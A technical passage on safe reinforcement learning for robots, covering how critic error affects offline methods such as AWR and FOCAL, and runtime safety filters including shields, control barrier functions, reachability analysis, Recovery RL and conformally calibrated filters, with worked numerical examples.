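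How far the actor moves from the logged action depends on the critic's slope, including any error in it. If the average Q-value is 100 and the slope is 8, the actor moves 0.1 away from the logged action. If a false peak raises the slope to 80, the actor moves 1.0 away, which is half the usual action range of −1 to 1.

### How exponential weights amplify critic error

Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) trains the actor to imitate the logged actions, weighting each one by exp(Â/τ), where Â is its estimated advantage and τ is a temperature. The actor therefore doesn't use the critic's gradient with respect to the action. A low temperature concentrates the weight on the actions with the highest estimated advantage.

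This keeps the actor close to the log, but it puts the critic's error into an exponent. Keswani and colleagues worked out the consequences for an advantage error that is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ. On average, the weight is the correct weight multiplied by

exp(μ/τ + σ²/(2τ²))

Even an error with a mean of zero inflates the average weight, because the exponential raises the weight for a positive error more than it lowers it for a negative error of the same size. The average weight is 65% too high when σ equals the temperature, and 7.4 times its correct value when σ is twice the temperature.

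The harm comes from errors that are larger for some actions than for others, since inflating every weight by the same factor would only make the updates larger. Suppose two actions are equally good, but one is common in the log, with σ = 0.2τ, and the other is rare, with σ = 2τ. On average, the rare action gets about seven times as much weight per record, only because the critic's estimates for it are less reliable.

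### FOCAL's theorem

Keswani and colleagues' own method, FOCAL, returns to following the critic's slope while staying near the logged action, as TD3+BC does. It has a reward critic and a hazard critic, which estimates the worst future violation (a reachability value). FOCAL uses these to sort the logged records:

- If the state and the action both seem safe, the actor moves towards higher reward.
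- If both seem unsafe, it moves towards lower hazard.
- If the two estimates disagree, FOCAL does not train the actor on that record.

In the first two cases, a penalty on the squared distance between the actor's action and the logged action keeps the two close. FOCAL never combines the two critics' gradients on the same record, so it needs no multiplier to balance reward against safety.

The theorem compares how critic error affects a single update in AWR and in FOCAL. For FOCAL, the variance of the update is at most

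w² × F × the average variance of the critic's error

where w is the weight on the critic's estimate and F measures how strongly the actor's distribution of actions responds to its own weights. The average is over the actions the actor generates for that record. The table shows what happens as the critic's error grows, with both variances relative to the middle row.

| Standard deviation of the error | Average AWR weight, relative to the correct weight | Variance of AWR update | Limit on variance of FOCAL update |
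|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5τ | 1.13 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| τ | 1.65 | 1 | 1 |
| 2τ | 7.4 | 627 | 4 |

Doubling the error from τ to 2τ multiplies AWR's variance by more than 600. FOCAL's limit grows in proportion to the error's variance, so it quadruples.

The theorem also bounds FOCAL's bias, the part of the mistake that would remain after averaging over many training runs of the critic. The bound depends on how much the critic's average error varies across the actions the actor generates. If the critic overrates all of them equally, the bias is zero.

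The AWR result in this comparison assumes that the error is normally distributed and the weights are uncapped. Most implementations cap the weights, which limits the variance but stops AWR from distinguishing between the best actions. With a cap of 20, for instance, every action whose advantage is more than three times the temperature gets the same weight.

For FOCAL, the theorem assumes that the critic's error has finite variance and that the actor adds normally distributed noise to its actions. F can grow in inverse proportion to the variance of that noise, so the guarantee weakens as the noise shrinks. The training loss uses the actor's output without this noise, so the theorem does not protect FOCAL, as trained, from wrong slopes at single actions.

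### FOCAL's results

Keswani and colleagues tested FOCAL on 26 simulated tasks, with three training runs per task and 20 episodes per run. Its average cost was within the limit on every task. In the table, a reward of 0 matches the worst episode in the log and a reward of 1 matches the best. A cost of 1 is at the limit. FISOR and LSPC are earlier methods that use weighted regression.

| Tasks | FOCAL: reward | FOCAL: cost | FISOR: reward | FISOR: cost | LSPC: reward | LSPC: cost |
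|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation and speed limits (9) | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 1.29 |
| Running and circling (8) | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Driving (9) | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.59 | 1.22 |

FISOR also stayed within the limit on every task, although it uses capped exponential weights. Such weights are therefore compatible with low average cost. FOCAL's main advantage over FISOR was higher reward on the first two groups of tasks.

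Staying within the limit greatly reduced FOCAL's reward on some tasks. On the two button-pressing tasks it scored about 0, no better than the worst logged episode. On the swimming task it scored 0.13, while LSPC scored 0.62 and also met the limit. On a driving task with moderately difficult roads and dense traffic, FOCAL scored 0.42 and LSPC scored 0.81, again with both within the limit.

A result "within the limit" can also include more violations than the phrase might suggest. The driving tasks allowed an average cost of 5 per episode, and FOCAL averaged as much as 4.7. On one car navigation task, FOCAL's average cost was 0.65 of the limit, with a standard deviation of 1.10 across the three training runs. Costs can't be negative, so one of those runs must have had a cost nearly twice the limit. Sixty episodes per task are also too few to show that serious accidents are rare.

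In the most direct test of the theorem's idea, Keswani and colleagues replaced FOCAL's actor update with AWR, capped the weights as in FISOR, and left everything else unchanged. On both tasks, a speed-limited Ant and a circling drone, the AWR version's cost varied more during training and exceeded the limit several times, while FOCAL's stayed below it. This agrees with the theorem and extends the comparison to capped weights. But the test covers only two tasks and did not measure the critics' errors, so it does not establish that error amplification caused the difference.

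Some of FOCAL's performance comes from how it chooses actions after training. At each step, the actor generates 16 candidates. FOCAL discards those the hazard critic rates unsafe and takes the remaining one with the highest estimated reward. If the critic rates all of them unsafe, FOCAL takes the one rated least hazardous. On Hopper, going from one candidate to 16 raised the reward from 0.50 to 0.83 and reduced the cost from 0.40 of the limit to zero. Even with one candidate, FOCAL met the limit on all five tasks in this test, so training alone was enough to meet it.

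Another experiment kept only the 20% of logged episodes with the lowest cost. FOCAL's cost stayed at zero on the three tasks tested, but its reward fell from 0.81 to 0.46 on Ant and from 0.83 to 0.27 on Hopper. Training on logs from a robot operated very cautiously may therefore produce an overly cautious policy. The retained episodes still contained some violations, so the experiment does not show the effect of training on a log with none.

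### Slow drift in the wrong direction

Like PPO's clipping limit, a trust region moves with the policy, so it does not limit the total effect of many updates. If a critic always overrates speed, small steps only delay the effect. At 0.007 m/s per update, the robot could go from 0.5 to 1 m/s in about 71 updates, and SB-TRPO's training runs had 1,000. If the critic's errors pointed in random directions, they would partly cancel, and 71 updates would typically change the speed by only about 0.06 m/s.

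CPO would stop the drift if the extra cost showed up in its measurements. But if the danger is a rare collision, the robot may reach full speed before one occurs.

Methods that stay near logged actions do not drift this way, because the log is fixed. However, small deviations can add up over an episode. A robot that steers slightly further left than the log at every step may reach places the log never covered, where both the critic and the actor must extrapolate. And if the log shows the robot passing people at speed but contains no collisions, a policy that stays close to it will keep driving fast past people.

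When the robot can gather data, an engineer can also measure the policy's divergence from a fixed reference, the last policy that passed a safety test. In the drift from 0.5 to 1 m/s, this divergence would reach 50, although no single update exceeded 0.01. Once the divergence exceeds a chosen threshold, the engineer should pause training and remeasure the critic's error near hazards. The new policy should become the reference only if it passes the same safety test.

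## Checking actions at run time with safety filters and shields

Cautious critics and limits on policy change make dangerous actions rarer, but some remain in the finished policy. A safety filter checks each action just before the robot carries it out and changes it if necessary. The filter can keep the robot safe even when the reward and cost critics are badly wrong, as long as its check does not depend on their estimates.

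### The parts of a safety filter

Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, divide a filter into three parts:

- a fallback policy that can keep the robot safe
- a monitor that predicts whether safety would still be possible after the proposed action
- an intervention rule that changes the action if the monitor rejects it

*Human-AI Safety* (2024) points out that an action that breaks no rule now can lead to a state from which failure is unavoidable, so the monitor has to look ahead. A robot moving at 3 m/s towards a wall 1 m away has not hit anything yet, but it may no longer be able to stop. Keswani and colleagues call a state feasible if some policy could satisfy the safety constraint at every future step. A filter has to keep the robot in feasible states, which is stricter than avoiding immediate violations.

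The argument that a filter works is a proof by induction. The robot starts in a state where the fallback would keep it safe. At each step, the filter allows the actor's action only if the fallback would still work afterwards. Otherwise it uses the fallback, which leads to another state where the fallback works. The robot therefore always has a safe option, however bad the actor is. The argument fails if the monitor approves an action it should reject, or if the fallback does not work as expected.

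Some filters leave the actor's actions unchanged until the robot reaches the edge of the safe set, then switch entirely to the fallback. Wang and colleagues warn that control can switch rapidly between the actor and the fallback, making the robot's motion erratic. Other filters choose the permitted action closest to the one the actor proposed, which gives smoother corrections.

### Shields

A shield is a filter that a program derives from a formal specification and a simplified model of the robot's surroundings. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the method with a water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second when the valve is open, and out at 0 to 1 litres per second. Each time the valve opens or closes, it must stay that way for at least three seconds.

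The engineer writes these rules in temporal logic, a language for rules that use terms such as "always" and "in the next step". The program then treats the problem as a game in which the environment picks any flow the model allows and the controller picks a valve setting. It searches the game's 602 states for those from which the controller can always keep to the rules, whatever the environment does. The shield allows only actions that are certain to lead to another of these states.

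The resulting shield does not let the valve open when the level is above 93 litres. In the worst case, three seconds of inflow at 2 litres per second with no outflow adds 6 litres, which would bring a tank at 94 litres to 100. When the tank runs low, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because three seconds with the valve closed could drain 3 litres.

A shield can give the actor a list of permitted actions to choose from, or it can replace a forbidden action after the actor has chosen. The second method also works with an already trained policy. In a driving simulation, the shield's only information about the car was which side was within 60 pixels of a wall. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. Computing the shield took two seconds.

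The model can leave out detail, but it must allow everything the real system can do. If water could really flow in at 2.5 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres could overflow the tank. Alshiekh and colleagues' method deliberately counts any behaviour outside the model as a win for the controller, so the guarantee no longer holds once the real system does something the model doesn't allow.

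Shields also need a manageable list of actions. A robot with 12 joints and ten torque levels per joint has 10¹² possible commands. Shields are therefore better suited to decisions such as whether to enter a corridor than to individual motor commands.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function works directly with continuous commands. It is a function h of the robot's state that is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. The filter requires

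rate of change of h ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. The safety margin h may shrink quickly while it is large, but only slowly when it is small, and not at all when it reaches zero.

*Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) developed this approach with cars in mind. At each step, the filter looks for the command u that meets the condition and is closest to the actor's command:

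minimise |u − u_actor|² subject to the barrier condition

*Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) uses the same filter. When the command enters the equations of motion linearly, the filter is a quadratic program, which computers solve quickly.

Suppose a controller directly sets the speed of a robot that is 1.0 m from a wall and must stay at least 0.2 m away, so its margin h is 0.8 m. If the margin may shrink by at most 10% in each 0.1-second step, the robot can move at most 0.08 m closer in the next step, which caps its speed at 0.8 m/s. The filter passes a proposed speed of 0.5 m/s unchanged and reduces 1.5 m/s to 0.8 m/s. The cap is the same even if the reward critic rates 1.5 m/s as best and the cost critic rates it as perfectly safe.

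After one step at the cap, the margin is 0.72 m and the cap is 0.72 m/s. After a second step, both have fallen to about 0.28. The margin keeps shrinking but never reaches zero.

### Sensing errors, delays and weak brakes

The calculation assumes that the robot's distance from the wall is measured exactly. If the sensor reads 0.1 m too far, the robot is really 0.9 m away when the filter allows 0.8 m/s. It would slow down as the reading approached 0.2 m, but its true distance would then be only 0.1 m. If the error can never exceed 0.1 m, the engineer can fix this by subtracting 0.1 m from the measured margin, which lowers the cap to 0.7 m/s. The drawback is that the robot may stop as far as 0.4 m from the wall if the sensor reads too near.

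A delay has a larger effect. Suppose the robot is already moving at 0.8 m/s and each command takes effect after 0.5 seconds. If the filter does not account for the delay, the robot ends up about 0.14 m from the wall, which breaks the limit by 6 cm. With a delay of one second, it would hit the wall. To allow for the half-second delay, the filter must use the margin that will remain when the command takes effect. The robot will have covered another 0.4 m by then, so the new command can be at most 0.4 m/s.

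| Situation | Margin to use | Speed cap |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect sensing, no delay | 0.8 m | 0.8 m/s |
| Sensor may be wrong by 0.1 m | 0.7 m | 0.7 m/s |
| Commands take 0.5 s to act | 0.4 m | 0.4 m/s |
| Both | 0.3 m | 0.3 m/s |

The standard definition of a control barrier function assumes that no outside forces act on the system, as *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) makes explicit. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a disturbed system stays within a set slightly larger than the safe set. In the wall example, a slope that adds 0.1 m/s towards the wall would let the robot come within 0.1 m of it. There the filter would command a reverse speed of 0.1 m/s, which cancels the speed added by the slope.

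Weak brakes can leave the filter without a solution. Following the cap from 0.80 down to 0.72 m/s in 0.1 seconds takes a deceleration of 0.8 m/s². If the brakes can deliver only 0.5 m/s², no available command meets the condition. In *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) derive tests for systems with linear equations of motion that show in advance where such conflicts can occur. The engineer also has to decide what the robot should do if the filter finds no solution, because passing the actor's command through unchanged would be dangerous.

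A barrier filter can also keep the robot safe but prevent it from finishing its task. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses how filters create unwanted resting points and endless cycles. For example, if a pillar stands directly between a robot and its goal, the permitted command closest to "drive forward" may be "stop", and the robot will stay there.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

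The robot with weak brakes could in fact stop in time, because braking from 0.8 m/s at 0.5 m/s² takes 0.64 m and it has 0.8 m. The barrier condition failed because h measured only distance and did not account for braking. Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023) note in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that there is no general recipe for finding a good barrier function.

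Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes a suitable function from the equations of motion. Let l(s) be the safety margin in state s. The reachability value is

V(s) = the largest possible value, over all ways of acting, of the smallest future margin

A robot in state s can avoid failure if and only if V(s) ≥ 0, so the states that meet this condition form the largest possible safe set. A barrier function may cover only part of that set.

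In the wall example, the best response is to brake as hard as possible, so the smallest future margin is the one left when the robot stops:

V = margin − speed²/(2 × braking rate)

With a margin of 0.8 m and a braking rate of 0.5 m/s², V is +0.16 m at 0.8 m/s and −0.20 m at 1 m/s. In the second case, the robot would stop only as it touched the wall. The highest feasible speed is 0.89 m/s. A filter based on V leaves the actor's actions unchanged until V falls to zero, then brakes fully.

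Most robots have no such simple formula, so a program has to calculate V on a grid covering every combination of the state variables. With 50 values per variable, five variables need about 312 million grid points and six need 15.6 billion. *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (Chen, Francis and colleagues, 2021) puts the practical limit for direct use at four or five dimensions. That is enough for a simple car with a position, heading, speed and turning rate, but not for a humanoid.

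The program normally does this calculation in advance, so the robot only looks up stored values, which may no longer apply if the surroundings change. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (2026) instead presents a solver that runs in real time on a graphics processor.

If the robot already has a reliable backup controller, the filter can use it to check actions in simulation. In model predictive shielding, the filter simulates the actor's next action followed by the backup, and allows the action if the simulated robot reaches safety. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares this method with two related ones, Backup CBF and gatekeeper. The filter permits only states from which that particular backup works.

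Randomness complicates all these methods. Ganai and colleagues point out that when the robot or its surroundings behave randomly, even the safest policy has some chance of violating the constraint in many states, so feasibility is no longer a yes-or-no question. They therefore estimate the probability of ever violating the constraint. This probability is 1 in an unsafe state, and in any other state it is the average of the probabilities at the possible next states.

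### Using a learned critic as the monitor

A robot that relies on a camera or handles loose objects may have no usable equations of motion. A learned critic can then serve as the monitor by estimating how dangerous each action is, but this makes the safety check subject to critic error again.

Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, introduced such a filter, called SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning). The robot first practises where failures do little harm, and a critic learns to estimate the discounted probability of failure after each action. When the robot moves on to a harder task, the filter works as follows:

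1. Draw several candidate actions from the actor.
2. Discard those whose estimated failure probability is above a threshold ε.
3. Choose among the rest, favouring those the actor rates as more likely.
4. If none remain, take the candidate with the lowest estimate.

In simulation, a Minitaur robot that had practised at 0.3 m/s learned to run at 0.4 m/s. It fell in around 5% of attempts while learning, about a third as often as with ordinary SAC. A simulated hand learning to rotate a cube dropped it less often than with any other method, but performed the task less well than with ordinary SAC. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute its weaker performance to excessive caution.

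They also prove that the failure probability stays below the threshold, but under four assumptions:

- The critic's estimates are exactly right for every state and action the robot has experienced.
- Any action that can lead directly to failure does so with a probability above ε.
- The practice data cover every state and action that occurs in the new task.
- Every safe state has an action that can lead to another safe state.

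The first assumption rules out critic error altogether. The second rules out rare accidents. With a threshold of 5%, for example, no action can have a 1% chance of causing an immediate fall. Srinivasan and colleagues state that they make these assumptions only for the proof and not in the experiments.

### Recovery RL

SQRL's filter chooses among the actor's own suggestions, so it helps little if they are all dangerous. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) trains a separate recovery policy to lower the estimated danger, which is the higher of two critics' outputs. The recovery policy takes over whenever the estimate for the actor's action exceeds a threshold. The critics and the recovery policy first learn from recorded examples of violations.

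Because the critic discounts future violations heavily, the threshold can't be read as a probability of collision. In one navigation task, the discount factor was 0.8 and the threshold was 0.3. A collision that is certain to happen in five steps has a value of 0.8⁵, or 0.33, and triggers recovery, but one that is certain to happen in six steps has a value of 0.26 and does not. The discount factor and threshold therefore determine how much warning the recovery policy gets.

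Thananjeyan and colleagues compared methods by the ratio of successes to violations during training, adding 1 to each count to avoid dividing by zero. In six simulated tasks, with ten runs each, Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. The tasks included navigating a maze and removing a block from a group without toppling any others. On the block tasks, a recovery policy that planned with a learned model of the dynamics did much better than one that relied on the critic alone.

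In the physical test, a da Vinci Research Kit surgical robot had to bring its tool within 2 mm of a target without touching obstacles, using images from an overhead camera. The critic first learned from 6,000 recorded steps, 649 of which were violations. Over three runs, Recovery RL's ratio was about three times that of the better of the two comparison methods, SAC with no safety mechanism and SAC with a Lagrange multiplier.

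A high ratio does not mean violations are rare. A robot with 19 successes and 1 violation has the same ratio, 10, as one with 199 successes and 19 violations.

The share of violations that happened while the recovery policy was in control is more informative. In those cases the critic had detected the danger but the recovery failed, sometimes because the detection came too late. In the remaining cases the critic missed the danger.

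| Task | Recovery without a dynamics model | Recovery with a dynamics model |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 83% | 86% |
| Block extraction | 95% | 98% |
| Block extraction with a moving obstacle | 55% | 27% |
| Maze from camera images | 72% | 58% |
| Surgical robot from camera images | 0% | Not tested |

In the maze and basic block tasks, a better recovery policy or an earlier warning would help most. On the surgical robot, the critic gave no warning before any of the violations. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest also using the critic's warnings to call a human supervisor when recovery is hard to learn. This would have worked for most of the simulated violations but for none of those on the real robot.

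### How critic error gets through the filter

A filter that chooses among many candidate actions is more likely to let a dangerous one through. Suppose the critic wrongly approves 10% of dangerous actions. If the actor proposes one dangerous action, the filter has a 90% chance of catching it. If the actor proposes 16 dangerous candidates and the errors are independent, there is an 81% chance that at least one passes. Critics usually make similar errors for similar actions, so the real figure may be lower, but the filter still tends to select actions whose danger the critic underestimates.

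False alarms can also be a problem. If one step in 1,000 is dangerous and the critic wrongly rejects 5% of safe actions, there are about 50 needless interventions for each real danger. Every intervention puts the fallback in control, which may just mean a harmless stop for a wheeled robot, but a humanoid that freezes in mid-stride can fall over.

Chen and colleagues saw a fallback become dangerous in a racing simulation. The fallback, based on a simple model of the car, responded to danger by braking fully and steering towards the centre of the track. At first it helped a driver trained with SAC complete nearly 80% of a lap, compared with about 5% without it. As the driver learned to go faster, the same manoeuvre made the car lose grip and spin, and the driver completed less of the lap. A fallback therefore needs testing at the speeds the trained policy reaches as well as those it starts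 with.

The same study tested different ways of training the critic on two simple problems where the truly safe states are known. The score was the probability that the critic ranks a random unsafe state as more dangerous than a random safe one. A critic trained on the reachability value scored close to 1 on both problems. Its training target was

(1 − γ)l(s) + γ min(l(s), Q(s′, a′))

which keeps track of the smallest future margin instead of adding up costs. SQRL's critic did reasonably well on the easier problem but not on the harder one. Conservative Safety Critics, which raise cost estimates deliberately, did consistently worse than SQRL's. The comparison favours the reachability critic, because it learned from distances while the others learned only whether a failure had occurred. But many robots can measure distance, and learning from it does not require a collision.

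A filter trained on the same data as the cost critic adds little protection, because both will miss any danger absent from that data. The barrier filter in the wall example avoids this problem because it uses measured distance rather than past outcomes.

### Calibrating a learned filter

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a learned monitor's past errors into a safety margin. Suppose an engineer picks 99 test states, runs the fallback from each, records how far the critic overstated the smallest margin, and finds that the fifth-largest overstatement is 0.12 m. For a new state drawn in the same way, there is at least a 95% chance that the critic overstates the margin by no more than 0.12 m. The filter can therefore require a predicted margin of at least 0.12 m instead of zero.

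This guarantee holds regardless of how the critic works, but it requires the test states and the new state to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. It also holds only on average. If 5% of states are near hazards, a filter could be right in only 57% of those states and 97% of the others and still reach 95% overall. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) describes several uses of the method in safety verification, including checks on neural networks that approximate reachability values.

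Changing the threshold changes when the fallback takes over, and so changes which states the robot visits. The test states then no longer represent the states the robot visits. To address this, *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) first adjusts the threshold with conformal prediction, then verifies the complete system on the states it reaches with the new threshold.

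*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) presents ACoFi, a safety filter that adjusts its threshold while the robot runs. After each step, the filter uses the new observation to recalculate the value of the action just taken. If the original estimate was too high by more than the current margin, the filter counts an error and becomes more cautious. Otherwise, it becomes slightly less cautious. In two simulated navigation tasks with camera input, ACoFi had fewer safety violations than a filter with a fixed threshold, especially in unfamiliar conditions.

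Over a long run, the share of steps with errors approaches a target that the engineer chooses. With a target of 5% and an adjustment rate of 0.05, the share is within 20/T of the target after T steps. The error rate could be as high as 10% over the first 400 steps and 5.5% over the first 4,000. The errors could still cluster when the robot is near a person.

An "error" here also means a disagreement between two estimates from the same critic, not a collision. If the camera cannot detect a glass door, both estimates will be high and the filter will record no error as the robot drives into it. Huriot and colleagues call their result a soft guarantee and say it does not certify the fallback as safe.

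### What each guarantee assumes

| Method | What it guarantees | Model | Disturbances | Sensing | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shield | The specification holds at every step | Includes everything the real system can do | Only those in the model | Correct readings of the variables in the model | The robot starts in a winning state |
| Control barrier function | A robot that starts in the safe set stays there | Exact equations of motion | None in the standard form | Exact state | Some available command always meets the condition |
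| Hamilton-Jacobi reachability | The same, for the largest possible safe set | Exact equations of motion | None in the basic form; within a known bound in robust forms | Exact state | The robot can carry out the computed safest action |
| SQRL | Discounted failure probability stays below a threshold | Exact critic; practice data cover the new task | Same kinds as in practice; no rare direct failures | The critic's inputs show the danger | Every safe state has a safe action |
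| Conformal calibration | The error margin is large enough with a chosen probability, on average | None for the critic | Same mixture as in the test data | Same errors as in the test data | Covered only if the tests include it |
| ACoFi | A long-run limit on the critic's disagreement with its own later estimates | None for the critic | Any | Unseen dangers go uncounted | Not certified |

Recovery RL has no row because Thananjeyan and colleagues leave formal guarantees to future work.

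The first three guarantees are absolute if their assumptions hold, but no real robot meets those assumptions exactly. An engineer can often assume a measured limit on the error instead of no error, as with the 0.1 m sensor error, and run the robot more slowly to allow for it. This is harder to do for the critic, because there is usually no known limit on its error in states it was not trained on.

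### Choosing a filter

Wang and colleagues base the choice of safety filter mainly on whether the robot's equations of motion are known and how many state variables it has. With known equations and few variables, they recommend either grid-based reachability, which gives the largest safe set, or a barrier function, which takes the least computation. For robots with many variables, they prefer learned versions of both. If the robot is accessible only as a black box, the natural choice is to learn the reachability value with reinforcement learning.

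| Method | Information needed | Computation per step | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield | Formal rules and a finite model | Table look-up | Reality does something the model left out |
| Control barrier function | Equations of motion and a suitable function h | One small optimisation | No command meets the condition, or the robot gets stuck |
| Grid-based reachability | Equations with at most about five variables | Look-up and a choice of safest action | Stored values no longer match the robot or its surroundings |
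| Simulated backup | A simulator and a backup controller | One or more short simulations | The real backup does worse than the simulated one |
| SQRL | Practice data that include failures | One critic evaluation per candidate | Missed dangers; no safe candidate |
| Recovery RL | Recorded violations | One critic evaluation, plus planning in the model-based version | Missed dangers; failed recoveries |
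| ACoFi | A learned filter and its running errors | A few critic evaluations and an updated list of errors | Adapts too late; misses dangers the critic cannot detect |

A robot can use more than one filter. For a humanoid near people, a barrier function based on measured distance could cap the walking speed, while a learned filter monitors balance, which is too complex for a grid-based filter. The two can conflict if the robot has to step towards a person to avoid falling. The engineer should decide in advance which filter takes priority and test the robot in that situation, because each filter's guarantee holds only if nothing overrides that filter.

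## Training the policy with a safety filter in place

If an engineer trains a policy normally and adds the filter only when the robot goes into use, the policy keeps outputting actions that the filter blocks, and the robot's motion can become jerky. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) compared this approach with training under the filter, using a simulated Crazyflie drone that learned to fly a figure of eight with PPO. Adding a filter after training lowered the average return from 222 to 200. Policies trained with the filter reached up to 214 and broke a constraint in about 0.2% of training steps, compared with 83% without it.

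A safety filter protects the robot during training. But it sometimes makes the robot carry out a different action from the one the actor proposed, which can introduce new errors into the actor's update.

### Filter as environment, filter as policy

Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, analysed filters that replace an unsafe action with the closest safe one. If the filter counts as part of the environment, the critic scores the proposed action, and the Q-value is the return that follows a proposal after any correction. If the filter counts as part of the policy, the critic scores the executed action, and the actor's update passes backwards through the filter:

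slope for the proposal = critic's slope at the executed action × change in executed action per unit change in the proposal

Suppose a filter caps the speed-choosing robot at 0.5 m/s. Proposals of 0.6 and 0.9 m/s both make it drive at 0.5 m/s and earn a reward of 5. With the filter as part of the environment, the correct value of a proposed speed a is 10a up to the cap and 5 above it, so the slope drops from 10 to 0. With the filter as part of the policy, the critic's slope at 0.5 m/s is still 10, but changing a proposal above the cap doesn't change the executed speed, so the slope with respect to the proposal is 10 × 0 = 0. In both cases, an actor that proposes 0.9 m/s gets no useful slope. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing.

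The best achievable return is provably the same under both arrangements. The updates are also identical for A2C, a simpler relative of PPO whose critic estimates only the value of a state, but they differ for TD3.

The two arrangements are easy to mix by accident. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* advises training the critic on executed actions, because otherwise it credits outcomes to actions the robot never carried out. This works if the actor's update also goes through the filter. If the actor instead maximises the critic directly at its proposals, it relies on estimates for actions outside the training data. In the speed example, the critic would see only speeds up to 0.5 m/s. If it extended the line 10a beyond that range, it would value a proposal of 0.9 m/s at 9, and the actor would move towards 1 m/s.

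*Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this mixture with SAC. In seven of eight simulated tasks, the results matched those of a critic trained on proposals. In the eighth, balancing a pole on a moving cart, one of five runs never learned and violated a constraint in 92% of its test episodes.

### What a flat region does to the actor

The flat region does no harm in the speed example as long as the filter stays on, because 0.5 m/s is the best permitted speed. But suppose the robot carries a full tray and its true value is 5 − 20(a − 0.3)², which peaks at 0.3 m/s. If the actor proposes 0.9 m/s, the filter reduces the speed to 0.5 m/s, and the robot gets a value of 4.2 instead of the maximum of 5. The actor has no gradient toward lower speeds because the value is flat around its proposal. Exploration noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 m/s would almost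 never take the proposal below 0.5 m/s, so new data would not help.

Any slope that a learned critic has in the flat region is error, and it may point either way. Sometimes this error helps, because a neural network tends to round off the corner at the cap, which can leave a slope in the right direction just above it. Treating the filter as part of the policy gives no such accidental help, because the filter's slope there is exactly zero.

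When the action has several variables, the actor loses only the part of the slope that points straight out of the safe set. For example, a cap on forward speed leaves the slope for steering intact. At a corner of the safe set, where several limits apply at once, the actor loses the slope in more directions.

Random actions reduce the problem if some proposals still fall inside the safe set. Suppose the speed cap is 0.5 m/s and the policy draws speeds from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s. With a mean of 0.6 m/s, about 16% of proposals fall below the cap and provide evidence about whether slower is better. With a mean of 0.9 m/s, only about 1 in 30,000 do.

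Learning can fail if the filter maps much of the action range to a single action early in training. In *Koopman Control Barrier Filters*, 4 of 10 SAC runs on the cart-pole tasks never learned. In one of them, the filter mapped 55% of the action range to a single action, and the critic's estimates varied by less than 0.001 across the whole range, compared with 1.14 in a healthy run.

### Restoring the slope

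The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter makes a correction:

penalty = w × |proposed action − executed action|²

With w = 1, a proposal of 0.6 gets a penalty of 0.01 and a proposal of 0.9 gets a penalty of 0.16, so the two can now be told apart. Setting w = 0.3 fixed all four stalled cart-pole runs, while w = 1 fixed one of them only partly.

A reward penalty does not help if the filter is part of the policy, because it does not remove the zero in the filter's slope. Engineers can instead add the squared distance directly to the actor's loss. This added term covers only the current step, and it can push a proposal to the edge of the safe set but not further in. Markgraf and colleagues therefore proposed a penalty critic, a second critic that estimates total future corrections from the proposed action.

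They compared these remedies using TD3, with seven training runs per setting. The table shows average returns for three of their four tasks, using the best of four weights for each remedy. Returns closer to zero are better.

| Task | Environment, no remedy | Environment, reward penalty | Policy, no remedy | Policy, distance loss | Policy, penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
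| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |

Treating the safety filter as part of the environment was clearly better on the quadrotor and navigation tasks when no remedy was used. Adding a remedy made treating the filter as part of the policy competitive or better, but training took about 3 to 12 times as long. Returns varied widely between runs, and choosing the best weight after seeing the results makes every remedy look better than it is.

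The weight w of the reward penalty strongly affects the results. On the pendulum, a penalty with w = 2 lowered the return from −11.5 to −45.5, although the filter hardly ever intervened even without it. For A2C on the navigation task, w = 1 raised the number of interventions per episode from 57 to 100 and lowered the return from −19.5 to −50.2.

Changing the filter or the actor's loss can also help. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) replaces the abrupt switch to a fallback with a gradual one, so the executed action still depends on the actor. The policy also explores less as the safety margin shrinks. Ju and colleagues add an "anticipation loss" to PPO that pulls the actor's proposed actions towards the filtered ones, and its gradients pass through the filter.

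### When a recovery controller takes over

A recovery controller may act for many steps in a row, which causes a different error in PPO. Suppose the actor's speed has a mean of 0.4 m/s and a standard deviation of 0.05, and the recovery controller stops the robot. If the program records the executed speed of 0 as the actor's choice, the push on the mean is

Â × (0 − 0.4)/0.05² = −160Â

where Â is the estimated advantage. This is eight times the push from an action one standard deviation from the mean.

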